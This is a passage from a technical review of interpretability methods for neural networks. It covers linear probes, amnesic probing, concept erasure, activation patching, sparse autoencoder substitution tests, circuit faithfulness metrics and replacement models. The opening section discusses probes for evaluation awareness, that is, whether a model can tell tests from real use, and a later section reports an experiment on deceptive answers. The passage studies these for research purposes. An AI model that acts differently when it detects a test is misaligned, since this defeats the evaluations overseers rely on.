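Random labels and input-only baselines are of limited help in telling whether a probe detects a property or a surface feature that accompanies it throughout the dataset. This problem recurs with probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real users' messages, which look very different.

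Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and then had another model rewrite users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations, but none of a set of conversational test prompts. Rewriting users' messages in an academic tone without the rigid layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style. Devbunova then trained a second probe on data in which both classes contained both formats. It misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational test prompts as evaluations.

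Devbunova takes this as evidence that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label. That may be right, but all the deployment prompts in the second training set came from one collection of user chats, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection instead.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much a probe for evaluation awareness depends on the wording of the prompts that define it. The probe's direction is the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation minus the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. Its score is how well that direction separates 400 other prompts. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tried all 36 combinations with the same task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the combination.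 A researcher could therefore have concluded that larger models are more aware of being tested, or less aware, depending on the wording they chose. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

A classifier that saw only which words appeared in the 400 prompts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël points out that comparing it with the probe is unfair, since the classifier trained on the labels of those prompts and the probe did not. The result still shows that a high score on this dataset is weak evidence that the model represents being tested. Noël leaves open whether models do represent it.

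In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion than their experiment allows. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems, taken from three different benchmarks, with 100% accuracy. The researchers then removed from the activations everything linearly predictable from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

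Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe detected only format. But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the source also removed the label and any real difference in reasoning. The experiment shows that the probe's 100% accuracy could reflect either format or reasoning. Telling them apart would require each type of reasoning to appear in each format.

### Truth probes on new tasks

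Many researchers have looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that had learned only whether the city and the country match would make this mistake.

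In the middle layers, probes trained on the same simple statements did work on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues infer that the early-layer probes picked up surface features and that the model had not yet computed truth in those layers. For arithmetic, truth became readable only in later layers. The text determines the truth value from the start, but the network takes several layers to make that information usable by a linear probe.

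In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to detect a related property, whether the model's own answer is correct. Most of the probes did much worse on the other datasets than on their own. Probes for general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics did not. Training on six datasets did not produce a probe that worked well on the seventh. Most pairs of probes also had directions that were far apart. The failed transfers are better evidence than the angles, because two probes can point in different directions and still read the same property if the layer stores it more than once.

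A truth probe may also fail because the model lacks a consistent truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) challenges the assumption that every language model has one, and finds that simple supervised probes are enough when a model does represent truth distinctly. If so, a more elaborate probe will not help when the model lacks that direction.

### What a controlled probe establishes

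A probe that passes the right controls shows that a specified family of decoders can recover a property from a specified layer better than a specified baseline can. If the probe also works on data where the usual surface cues point the other way, such as negated statements or reformatted messages, it is more likely to be detecting the property it is labeled with. This evidence is enough to support an explanation as faithful to the information in the layer, for the range of inputs the researcher tested.

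A successful probe is not enough to show what the network does with the information in a layer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the SAE features that a published truth probe reads with those that matter to the answers of Gemma 2 9B. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to.

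## How can information be readable in a layer and still go unused?

Training adjusts a network's weights to make its outputs more accurate. Removing information that never affects the output would not improve accuracy, so training does little to remove it from a layer.

Readable but unused information can get into a layer in several ways. In a transformer, the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers have added. Attention mixes information between positions, even in an untrained network. Properties also correlate with one another. For example, if a layer encodes which verb appears in a sentence, for whatever purpose, a probe can also detect whether the sentence is in the past tense.

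### Properties the task never required

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find a property that did not help a network during training. They trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. Another set of the same size mixed the tenses. They froze the trained networks and trained probes to tell past from present in new sentences. For one type of network, probe accuracy was 82.8% after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the mixed training, where chance is 50%.

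Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, pretrained on a large body of text. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which were still above chance. Whether tense had been useful still made almost no difference.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks solved the task just as well and kept less information about the c. Limited space evidently makes a network drop some of the information it doesn't need, but these networks had between 10 and 600 units, and the residual stream of a large language model has far more space.

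### Amnesic probing

To find out which properties a trained model uses, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed them from the model's activations and measured the effect on its output. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the part of each activation h that lies along the classifier's direction. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is h − (w·h)w.
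3. Train a new classifier on what remains. It will often find another direction that predicts the property, so remove that one too. Repeat until no classifier beats guessing the commonest label by more than one percentage point.
4. Run the rest of the network on the result and compare its output with the original.

For a property with many labels, each round removes one direction per label. Steps 1 to 3 are known as iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

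Any damage to an activation can hurt the output, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the model after the removal and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

They tried this on the last layer of BERT, which predicts the word at each position. That word was in the input, so BERT was right 94% of the time before anything was removed.

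| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11% | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13% | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 32% | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 86% | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
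| End of a phrase | 59% | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could read where phrases start and end from BERT's activations, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Removing information about 12 parts of speech lowered it by 32 points. Removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage, so that result is much harder to interpret.

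Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. They then hid the words that BERT had to predict and repeated the removal of phrase-boundary information at every layer. This did the most harm in the middle layers, so the information in the last layer may be left over from a computation that BERT had already finished.

### What removal misses and what it damages

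The classifier in step 1 may find a direction that mixes the target property with others. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the property has its own entries in the activation that predict it perfectly. A common type of classifier is trained to make the gap between the two groups as wide as possible. If another property correlates with the target, tilting the direction towards it can widen the gap.

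Suppose an activation has two entries (p, g), where p encodes a person's profession and g their gender. The network outputs the sign of p and ignores g. Because the two correlate in the training data, a classifier for gender finds the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing this direction turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24), which flips the output. It turns (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2), which leaves the output unchanged. The network's accuracy falls, so amnesic probing wrongly suggests that the network had used gender. Removing random directions for comparison would not reveal the mistake, because in a large activation a random direction is unlikely to contain much of p.

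Later methods remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which is the average activation for that label minus the average for all other labels. LEACE uses a projection, and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains that no linear predictor can then do better than one that always gives the same answer.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated half of the BERT experiments with these methods. They could not repeat the experiment on phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. When they removed grammatical relations with INLP, word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it further, to 4.7%. LEACE removed only 41 directions and left accuracy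 at 86.8%, compared with 93.7% after removing 41 random ones. BERT's last layer seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 7 points, not the 87 that the original experiment suggested.

The true drop could be larger than 7 points, because LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors, and later layers may use information that is present in a nonlinear form. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) try to remove that information too in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder to turn an activation into an erased version, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the erased version and the property's value. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises any statistical dependence between the erased version and the property. If the rebuilding is perfect and no dependence remains, the erased version keeps everything in the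 activation except the property.

The proof assumes that the property is independent of everything else in the activation, an assumption Simai and colleagues acknowledge is idealised. If the property can be inferred from the remaining content, no method can erase the property and keep all of that content. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures how much usefulness an activation loses during nonlinear erasure. The loss was smaller for more capable models, whose activations separate properties better.

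It may be better to replace a property than to remove it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". Separate probes were used to score each method from 0 to 1 on completeness (whether it changed the subject's grammatical number as intended) and selectivity (whether it left the other noun's number alone). In the last layer, INLP, which removes the property, scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation to the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

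Part of INLP's low score may come from the measurement. Every English subject is singular or plural, so the scoring probes were never trained on an activation without grammatical number. Neither was the rest of BERT, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting its behavior after a removal.

### Counting objects and converting numbers

Patching avoids some of these problems because it inserts an activation that the network itself produced. According to Barez and colleagues, amnesic probing tests whether behaviour depends on the information, while patching can test whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

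Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching on a vision transformer they had trained to count up to ten black shapes. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of patches and keeps a vector for each, which it updates at every layer. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that vector.

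Huang and Chang took an image with two shapes and made a copy without the second one. They copied the activation at the first shape from the two-shape image into the one-shape image. In the middle layers, this patch changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the first shape was the same in both images and linear probes could recover the count from these activations only poorly. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy on the shapes' activations, but patching them did not change the answer. Probes on the class token exceeded 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

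The final-layer result makes sense because, in this network, the patches can affect the answer only through the class token. Once attention stops moving information from the patches to that token, the count can remain readable at the patches without affecting the answer.

The middle-layer result is less surprising given that the probes had to pick the exact count from ten options, whereas the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. Patching one shape's activation from a three-shape image into a one-shape copy raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. These activations seem to carry rough information about the count, enough to shift the answer but not enough for an accurate ten-way probe. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images on a single trained network.

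Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with a known formula. Their transformers received a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and had to output that digit of N in base B. For example, 255 is 15×16 + 15, so in base 16 its digit at position 0 is 15. The formula is

digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. A network that followed the formula would compute Bᴰ first, then the quotient N / Bᴰ, then the digit.

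Three trained networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of N and B. Linear probes found the intermediate results in a plausible order at the position of D. They recovered Bᴰ perfectly at layer 0 and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient at layer 2. A linear prediction from N, B and D explained only 25% of the variance in Bᴰ and 50% in the quotient. But the intermediate results were also substantially readable in untrained networks, in some cases almost as readable as after training.

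Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the position of D. They replaced the information that attention carries along this route with the corresponding information from another input. The quotient depends on both N and B, so if the output positions were reading it, the answer should change when the other input has a different N or B, but it never did. When only D differed, the networks gave the other input's answer 99.84% of the time.

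So the output positions receive information from this route about which digit to report, but they don't use the quotient that a probe can read there. A search for a small set of sufficient routes found that N, B and D mostly reach the output positions separately. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the networks then combine them.

### The features behind a truth probe

A probe's direction can affect behaviour even when many of the features that align with it do not. Tiwari and colleagues found little overlap between the SAE features that a truth probe reads and those that affect Gemma 2 9B's answers. They also counted how often removing features changed the model's answer when they had instructed it to answer deceptively about whether statements were true or false.

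Removing 23 features that ranked high on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers. Removing 23 that ranked high only for the probe changed 5.9%, and removing 23 random ones changed 1.0%. The features specific to the probe mattered less than the shared ones, but were still partly used.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction, 18.1% of the answers changed, so the probe had found something that affects the model's behaviour. But it was hard to tell from the probe's weights which features were responsible. Removing the 16 features that aligned best with the probe's direction changed 6.1% of the answers. This rose to 17.6% when they chose the 16 features by how strongly each was active as well as by alignment. These results come from one layer of one model.

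### Readable from the start of training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether steering along a probe's direction works as soon as the probe does, as it should if the direction affected behaviour automatically. The study used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. It covered six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training, with four types of task. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a linear probe could identify the target almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The models' own answers improved much later. For the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over the course of training.

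Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions. The effect was no different from random in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. The only helpful effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

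The experiment hardly shows representations becoming causal, although according to the paper's subtitle they become readable first and causal later. The models may not use the information, or they may use it along a different direction from the probe's. The measurements were also noisier in larger models. The largest effect was 0.016 on Xun's scale, and in the three largest models a random direction typically had an effect about that size or larger, so a small real effect would have gone unnoticed there. A replication on two OLMo 2 models gave weaker evidence for the same result. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), another study of Pythia, leaves open how task-relevant directions become connected to the output late in training.

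### A case where reading and intervening agree

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to continue lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The network received only the names of the moves, not the board. Nonlinear probes could still read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probes indicated a different board. The network switched to moves that were legal on the new board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

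Linear probes had done much worse, but in 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that they work well if they classify each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Changing the activation along the probes' directions changes the predicted moves to match. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a drop in accuracy would be, because we can predict from what the probes read which moves become legal after each edit.

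### Unused on which inputs?

An intervention can only show that a feature is unused on the inputs tested. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both seemed to represent green. Both were active when the researchers asked a language model for the colour of grass, and both directly promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

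The second feature connected strongly to later features involved in writing hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. Goel and colleagues therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. This time, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. Someone who had tested the feature only on the question about grass would have concluded that the model did not use it. Tests can miss a goal in the same way if it is inactive on most inputs.

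Goel and colleagues, who describe their results as preliminary, also tested whether a feature's later connections help predict which of several similar features will affect an answer. A language model ranked the candidates, scoring 0 if it always put the right one first and 1 if it always put it last. Information about later connections improved the average score from 0.446 to 0.355, so even then the predictions were often wrong.

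### When ablation has no effect

Removing a component can also leave the output unchanged even when the network uses that component on the input being tested. Suppose two entries of a layer both hold the same number, +1 or −1, and the network outputs the sign of their sum. Setting only one entry to 0 doesn't change the output, but setting both to 0 makes the sum 0 whatever the original number was. Testing the entries one at a time would therefore suggest that neither is used.

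Other parts of a network may also change what they do after an ablation. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention components that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they ablated these components, others that had previously contributed little did much of the copying instead. The ablation therefore had only a small effect on the output, which greatly understated how much the original components had contributed.

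In the number-base networks, Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions from reading the position of D at selected layers. Blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking layers 2 to 9 left it at 91%. Blocking layers 0 to 2 reduced accuracy to 56%, and blocking all the remaining layers as well reduced it to 32%, so the later reads mattered much more when the early ones were missing.

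Later layers can also recover information that was removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The removal had eliminated only what a linear classifier could find, and later layers used what was left to make much of the information linearly readable again.

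Features can cancel one another out. Tiwari and colleagues changed 31% of Gemma's answers by removing 96 of the features that their truth probe shared with the model, but only 10% by removing 126, because the additional 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction. An ablation that has no effect is therefore stronger evidence that the information is unused if researchers remove the candidate components both separately and together, and check whether other components change in response.

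## Is a description faithful if the network behaves the same when run on it?

Unlike ablation, which removes part of an activation, a substitution test replaces the whole activation with a version rebuilt from an explanation and checks whether the network still gives the same output. If the output barely changes, the explanation has kept most of what the later layers need for the inputs tested. The explanation can still be wrong about how the network uses that content, and it can fail on other inputs.

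### Loss recovered

Researchers mostly use this test on SAEs. They run a language model three times on the same text: once normally, once with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and once with zeros in its place. Each time they record the cross-entropy (CE), which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Its unit is the nat. The score is

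loss recovered = (CE with zeros − CE with reconstruction) / (CE with zeros − CE normally)

This is the CE recovered score described earlier, with zeros instead of the mean activation as the baseline. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it this way, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses that baseline.

Suppose a model's cross-entropy is 3.0 nats normally, 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction and 11.0 with the residual stream set to zero. The loss recovered is (11.0 − 3.2) / (11.0 − 3.0) = 97.5%. An SAE that raised the cross-entropy to 3.8 would still score 90%, although the model's typical probability for the correct token would have fallen by more than half. Both scores are high because zeroing the residual stream raises the cross-entropy so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

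*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) makes this criticism and suggests another measure, the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as the network does with the SAE's reconstructions inserted. An SAE with 16 million features scored 98.2% on GPT-4 by the zero baseline, but with its reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

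*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements on the Pythia models that allow a similar comparison. Inserting an SAE's reconstructions raised the cross-entropy of the model with 6.9 billion weights from 2.97 to 3.20 nats, while the untouched model with 1.4 billion weights scored 3.19. The insertion therefore cancelled the whole benefit of making the model five times larger.

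### Small errors with large effects

Researchers usually train SAEs to minimise the squared error between the activation h and its reconstruction h′. Squared error treats every direction in activation space alike, but the later layers do not. For a small error,

change in output ≈ J (h′ − h)

where J, the Jacobian, is a table that lists how fast each output changes with each entry of the activation. An error in a direction that the later layers ignore has no effect, while an equally large error in a direction they are sensitive to can change the answer. This is why, in the four-number example, an explanation could capture 97% of the variance and lose the only entry that affected the output.

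Trained networks show the same problem. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned to identify one easy and one hard feature of its input. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when only the two directions of greatest variance were kept, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard feature.

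Squared error can still be a good guide when comparing similar SAEs. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, when only the size of the SAE varied, squared error and the change in the model's output fell together along a smooth curve.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs directly on the substitution test. They inserted each reconstruction into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers, and penalised the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the original ones. They kept the usual penalty on active features but dropped the squared error. These end-to-end SAEs needed far fewer features for about the same increase in cross-entropy:

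| Trained to match | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Inserting the reconstruction from the SAE trained only to match the output moved the activations in every later layer much further from the originals than inserting an ordinary SAE's reconstruction did. The network was computing nearly the same output in a different way, perhaps through transformations in later layers that it normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third kind of SAE, which also had to keep the later activations close to the originals. In the last layers, its errors were about as small as an ordinary SAE's, and it still needed only about half as many active features.

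Optimising a test score directly often makes the score less informative. Braun and colleagues reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to train for that. But their results show that matching the output alone is too weak a target. Matching the later activations as well puts tighter limits on how the network reaches its output, though these SAEs could still in principle use a different mechanism between one layer and the next.

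### What replaces the rest of the network?

Some explanations pick out a part of the network, called a circuit, and claim that it performs a task. To test the claim, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the network still does the task. The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store. They scored it by how strongly the network preferred "Mary" to "John":

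difference recovered = (score for "Mary" − score for "John", circuit only) / (the same difference, full network)

Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the full network's preference for "Mary". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this score depends heavily on details of the test. Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. When Miller and colleagues used the output from a single such sentence instead, the score fell. When they ablated connections between components rather than whole components, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full network did. This matters because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections,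 so ablating connections tests their claim more closely.

Good averages also hid large differences between sentences. With the original method, the circuit's preference was much stronger than the full network's on some sentences and reversed on others. An explanation that is right only on average may miss whatever makes those sentences different.

Knowing exactly how a network works may not settle which test is best, because whether a connection belongs to the circuit can depend on the kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had generated from a short program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries information about position, which is the same for every input. If researchers replace what the connection carries with its value from another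 input, the position information survives and the network still works. If they replace it with zeros, the information is lost and the network fails. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under ablation with zeros but not under ablation with values from another input.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. If the circuit should include the parts that lead the network to predict a name, replacing activations with zeros is appropriate. If the researcher wants to take those parts for granted and explain only which name the network predicts, replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences is better. A faithfulness score of 87% means little unless the reader knows which ablation was used.

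### Replacement models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the feedforward part of every layer at once with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that models a computation instead of an activation. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the output of the feedforward parts at that layer and all later ones. The attention parts stay as they are. The result is a replacement model made of features that people can try to interpret.

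In an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model tested predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, which made it harder than ordinary text. Even so, a model whose predictions differ from the original's this often is a poor substitute for it.

For a closer match, Ameisen and colleagues built a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They held the original model's attention patterns fixed, along with the factors the network uses to rescale its activations. Then they added an error term at each step to correct the transcoder's errors. These error terms guarantee that the local model's output matches the original's exactly, so even a useless transcoder would pass this substitution test if its error terms were large enough.

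The local model is useful because we can trace its steps. The input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activity times the weight of the connection between the two features. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the answer. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the prompt and the rest came from the error terms.

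The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the answer "B" came from a feature active just after the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step was part of the attention computation.

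### Dallas, Texas and Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method in an experiment that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have reached "Austin" by working out the state first, or by recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other went more directly from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph described the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model.

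Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital led the model to continue with something that was not a capital. The swap that made the model answer "Sacramento" used the California features from the graph of a second prompt, in which Oakland replaced Dallas.

The swap is much stronger evidence than matching outputs, because it took place in the real model, where no error terms could guarantee the result.

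The experiment has limits. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its usual value, a stronger change than removing it. Their method also held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the predicted effects on earlier features were bound to appear. They therefore relied mostly on what the model wrote afterward. They chose successful cases to present, and estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

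Ameisen and colleagues tested the method more generally by making the same changes to features in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for long chains of steps.

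### The same outputs by a different mechanism

Olah's toy model shows how a replacement can go wrong even when it reproduces its training data well. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It uses two units per number, one active when the number is positive and one when it is negative. A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same mechanism.

Olah then repeated one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that recognised this list and output all its absolute values. The original network processes the list like any other. The transcoder memorised it because training penalised active features, and one feature for the whole list incurs a smaller penalty than three for its separate entries.

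The difference shows up when we change the input slightly. Suppose the memorised feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs. On the repeated list this gives 3 − 2 = 1 for each output, which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.9, the original network outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the memorised feature on its own gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because it makes each output depend on all three inputs.

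This difference is visible in the Jacobian, so Olah tried penalising transcoders whose Jacobian differed from the original's. The penalty removed the memorised feature, but some of the others remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the results very preliminary and does not expect an exact match to be desirable in real networks. If networks store many features in the same units, some of their sensitivity is a side effect of this sharing, and an explanation should leave it out.

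Cross-layer transcoders are prone to another error, which is skipping intermediate steps. In the toy model of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the original network's first layer checks whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. In the original network, the second layer depends on the first layer's results, and cutting that link breaks the computation.

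Training encourages this shortcut because the penalty is mainly on activating features. Once a feature is active, letting it write to later layers as well adds little to the penalty. Results from GPT-2 small suggest the same effect. A cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders also trained jointly across all layers, but with features that each write to a single layer, showed no such imbalance. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2. But it matters for examples like Dallas, where the intermediate step is what the researchers want to find.

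One reader of that work objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different methods. Which method the network uses may not matter to someone who only wants to predict its answers, but it does matter to someone who plans to intervene on an intermediate step.

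### Outside the inputs that were tested

In practice, replacements often fail on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To predict the right closing bracket, the network has to find the matching opening bracket. They then simplified the vectors that determine which tokens the network attends to, keeping only a few of their main directions.

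On familiar patterns of brackets, the simplified network needed only four directions to make the same prediction as the original nearly every time. On new patterns, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Anyone who had studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

Another simplification, by Friedman and colleagues, restricted attention to the one position it already weighted most heavily. The simplified network matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better rather than worse. They also found gaps between the simplified and original versions of larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages, especially for predictions that depend on following a precise rule.

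The directions that seem most important therefore depend on which inputs researchers use to choose them. A direction needed only for unusual inputs may account for very little variance in ordinary ones. Ameisen and colleagues met a similar problem when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling. The local model gave the right output, as it always does, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

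### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. The lens keeps the activation and replaces all the later layers with a single linear map, whereas a substitution test replaces the activation and keeps the later layers.

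To build the lens for layer ℓ, one measures how a small change to the residual stream there, at position t, would change the residual stream in the final layer at the same position and every later one, t′. The average of these effects is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

To read an activation, one multiplies it by this table and then applies the network's usual last steps:

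lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the table of weights that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average over prompts is meant to separate a general tendency to talk about a concept from how the model uses the concept in one text.

Older lenses differ only in the linear map. The logit lens applies the last steps directly to the activation, as if J_ℓ were the identity. The tuned lens uses a map trained to predict the network's final output, but it tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps. Here again, training an explanation to reproduce the output can hide the content researchers are looking for.

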